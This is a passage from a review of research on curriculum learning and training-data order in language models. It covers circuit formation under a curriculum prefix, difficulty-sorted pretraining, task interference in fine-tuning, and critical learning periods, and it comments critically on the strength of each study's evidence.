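The team also tracked the circuit by collecting 272 predictions in natural text that the ordinary model got wrong early in training, then classifying each error at later checkpoints. An error was a *circuit failure* if the context contained a clear source for the answer but the model could not use it.

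| Training tokens | Circuit failures, ordinary run | Circuit failures, curriculum run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 37 | 50 |
| 0.6 billion | 9 | 1 |
| 1.2 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 100 billion | 2 | 0 |

By this count, the curriculum only sped up the circuit's formation. The curriculum model had a working circuit a few hundred million tokens earlier than the ordinary model, which had caught up after about 1% of its training. The team also scored both models' attention heads against a fixed set of reference heads. The curriculum model's heads matched more strongly up to 1.2 billion tokens, but the advantage had gone by 100 billion.

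The curriculum model's small lead in perplexity is harder to classify. The lead was 0.054 at 75 billion tokens, 0.055 at 90 billion and 0.055 at the end. If the curriculum model were only further along the same learning curve, its lead should have shrunk, because the ordinary model improved by 0.038 between 75 and 80 billion tokens but by less than 0.005 over the last five billion. The constant gap suggests that the two models settled on slightly different solutions. But the learning rate also fell, from roughly a quarter of its peak at 75 billion tokens to a tenth at the end, which may have preserved a gap that further training at a higher rate would have closed. Continuing both runs at a constant rate on the same new text would help distinguish these explanations.

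A model with a working circuit may learn other things sooner, which could explain the lead. The team tested this by pretraining two smaller models, one with the circuit-building prefix, and then teaching both the same facts. The model with the prefix did slightly better on every measure. However, the detailed results are suspicious. The paper lists nine pairs of losses to six decimal places, and in all nine the two models differ by a round amount, such as exactly 0.020000, 0.030000 or 0.024000. Separate training runs would almost never produce this pattern. Unless the researchers can explain it, the table should not be treated as evidence, and the pattern is also a reason to want the other results independently replicated.

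### Does the order within the prefix matter?

The team trained models with 160 million weights on the same selected samples in three orders to test whether the prerequisite has to come first. The table shows their perplexity after 2.5 billion tokens (lower is better).

| Order of the selected text | Overall | Code | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding and matching, then matching | 7.669 | 4.043 | 41.42 |
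| The two kinds interleaved | 7.687 | 4.056 | 41.37 |
| Matching, then binding and matching | 7.702 | 4.070 | 41.28 |

The orders rank as predicted on overall perplexity, but in exactly the reverse order on web text. The best and worst orders differ by 0.4%, with one run each. Gains in the three larger pairs of runs varied by 0.6 percentage points between sets of initial weights, so a difference this small would need to be tested with several seeds. The evidence that including some circuit-building text early speeds up the circuit's formation is considerably better than the evidence that teaching its parts in a particular order helps.

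### Easy text first, then a long ordinary run

Zhang and colleagues instead sorted text by general difficulty, without looking at circuits. They measured difficulty by vocabulary diversity, document length and how well the text compresses, and the separate gains from filtering and from order, described earlier, appeared in all three settings.

Some of Zhang and colleagues' other schedules changed the overall mixture much more. The researchers divided the text into ten groups by difficulty and made each group's share proportional to the square of its difficulty rank. The hardest group then supplies about a quarter of all tokens and the easiest less than 1%, instead of a tenth each. A gain from such a schedule could come entirely from the mixture rather than the order.

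The results for one of their six measures, Flesch Reading Ease, were strange. Models trained on text sorted by this measure started below the baseline and improved at a steady rate until the end. A high Flesch score means that a text is easy to read. The researchers report sorting by each measure from low to high and don't mention reversing this one. If they didn't reverse it, these models read the hardest text first, which would make them an accidental reverse-order control.

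The gains from a curriculum also lasted in longer runs. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 500 million weights on text sorted by vocabulary diversity, then continued from its best checkpoint on shuffled text until it had seen 100 billion tokens in all. It stayed ahead of the baseline at every checkpoint and finished about 3.1% ahead. Models with one and three billion weights kept leads of 2% to 3% in shorter runs.

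This is the strongest evidence among these pretraining studies that early data can have a lasting effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of order. The model that reached 100 billion tokens had skipped the hardest text, and Zhang and colleagues did not train the shuffled-subset models for as long. The benchmarks also measure ability only roughly at this scale. After ten billion tokens, one of the ordinary models scored 19% and 18% on two tests with four options per question, where guessing gives about 25%, and 49% on a test with two options. Small gains on an average that includes such scores are weak evidence of what the model has learned to do, and even weaker evidence about its circuits.

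### Fine-tuning on tasks that interfere

Order can matter more in fine-tuning, where a model trains on a few thousand examples of a few very different tasks. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) generated eight kinds of question from a collection of neuroscience papers, then fine-tuned language models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on different mixtures of them. In each run, they used 6,000 examples and tested the model on a kind of question it had not trained on.

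Training on some tasks lowered accuracy on others. In the largest model, replacing an average task with critiques of research methods lowered accuracy on multi-step questions by 9.7 percentage points. Training on the seven tasks other than multi-step questions in equal parts gave 22% accuracy on those questions, while dropping critiques and two more tasks gave 34%.

In a separate experiment, Siboni and Rostami found that changing only the order of the same examples changed accuracy on the target task when one of the training tasks interfered with it. They consider this a limitation of their main method, which treats a mixture as an unordered set. Their main text doesn't report the size of the effect. Forgetting is a likely cause, as when Chen and colleagues trained on mathematical subjects one after another. If the harmful task comes last, the model has no later examples to help it recover.

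The paper's title refers to an asymmetry between tasks. Replacing an average task with definitions raised accuracy on multi-step questions by 5.3 points, while adding multi-step questions to the mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Because these runs mixed their tasks, the results show which tasks to include but not which order is best, so they aren't evidence that definitions should come first.

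### A repeated order is a different intervention

The largest order effect in this literature comes from LeDoux's experiments on modular sums. Those experiments are already a poor basis for a claim about language models because of the weaknesses noted earlier in the shuffled baseline's learning rate and in when the successful runs stopped.

The fixed orders also repeated hundreds of times. A network that sees the same sequence of batches on every pass can benefit from a regular relation between neighboring batches, and each pass reinforces the effect. A language model trained on its text once lacks this repetition. A test closer to language-model pretraining would use enough distinct sums for a single pass, either grouped or shuffled, with a constant learning rate and a long shuffled phase at the end for both conditions.

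### When one kind of data arrives

Early training data can have effects that later data don't remove, as researchers first showed clearly in image classifiers. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) trained networks on blurred images, then switched to clear ones. The longer the blur lasted, the worse the final accuracy, even though every network then trained on clear images for a long time. Starting with upside-down images did no comparable lasting damage. Achille and colleagues compared the effect of blurring to what happens in animals whose sight never fully recovers after one eye is covered early in life.

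This design has the shared final phase that most of the language-model studies lack. But blurring removes fine detail from every image, whereas sorting text only postpones some of it. A model trained on sorted text still reads ordinary sentences early on, so there is less reason to expect permanent damage. The BERT experiment is a closer parallel, because its networks did not show the usual rise in grammatical attention when the researchers lifted the penalty too late.

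The Tencent team's work also bears on when a particular kind of text is useful. They stopped the circuit-building prefix at different points and compared perplexity after three billion tokens:

| Length of the prefix | Perplexity | Gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.92 | – |
| 0.3 billion tokens | 25.85 | 0.3% |
| 0.6 billion | 25.74 | 0.7% |
| 1.2 billion | 25.68 | 0.9% |
| 2.0 billion | 25.78 | 0.6% |

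The gain peaks soon after the circuit forms, at around 0.6 billion tokens by the team's tests. This fits the idea that such text helps most while the circuit is still developing, although single runs can't reliably rank the last three lengths. Samples chosen using influence scores from the partly formed teacher were more useful than those chosen using scores from the same teacher at the end of its training, so text that seems important to a finished circuit is not always the text that helps to build it. The two selections had only about half their samples in common.

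The best-controlled example of data order having a lasting effect on behavior remains Bruijns and colleagues' artificial-language experiment, in which networks trained on few rule-breaking sentences early on still followed the rules better after identical fine-tuning. Large pretraining studies rarely include the fine-tuning step and usually compare models on benchmarks at the end of pretraining. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that models with similar scores at that point can differ in ways that appear only in later training.
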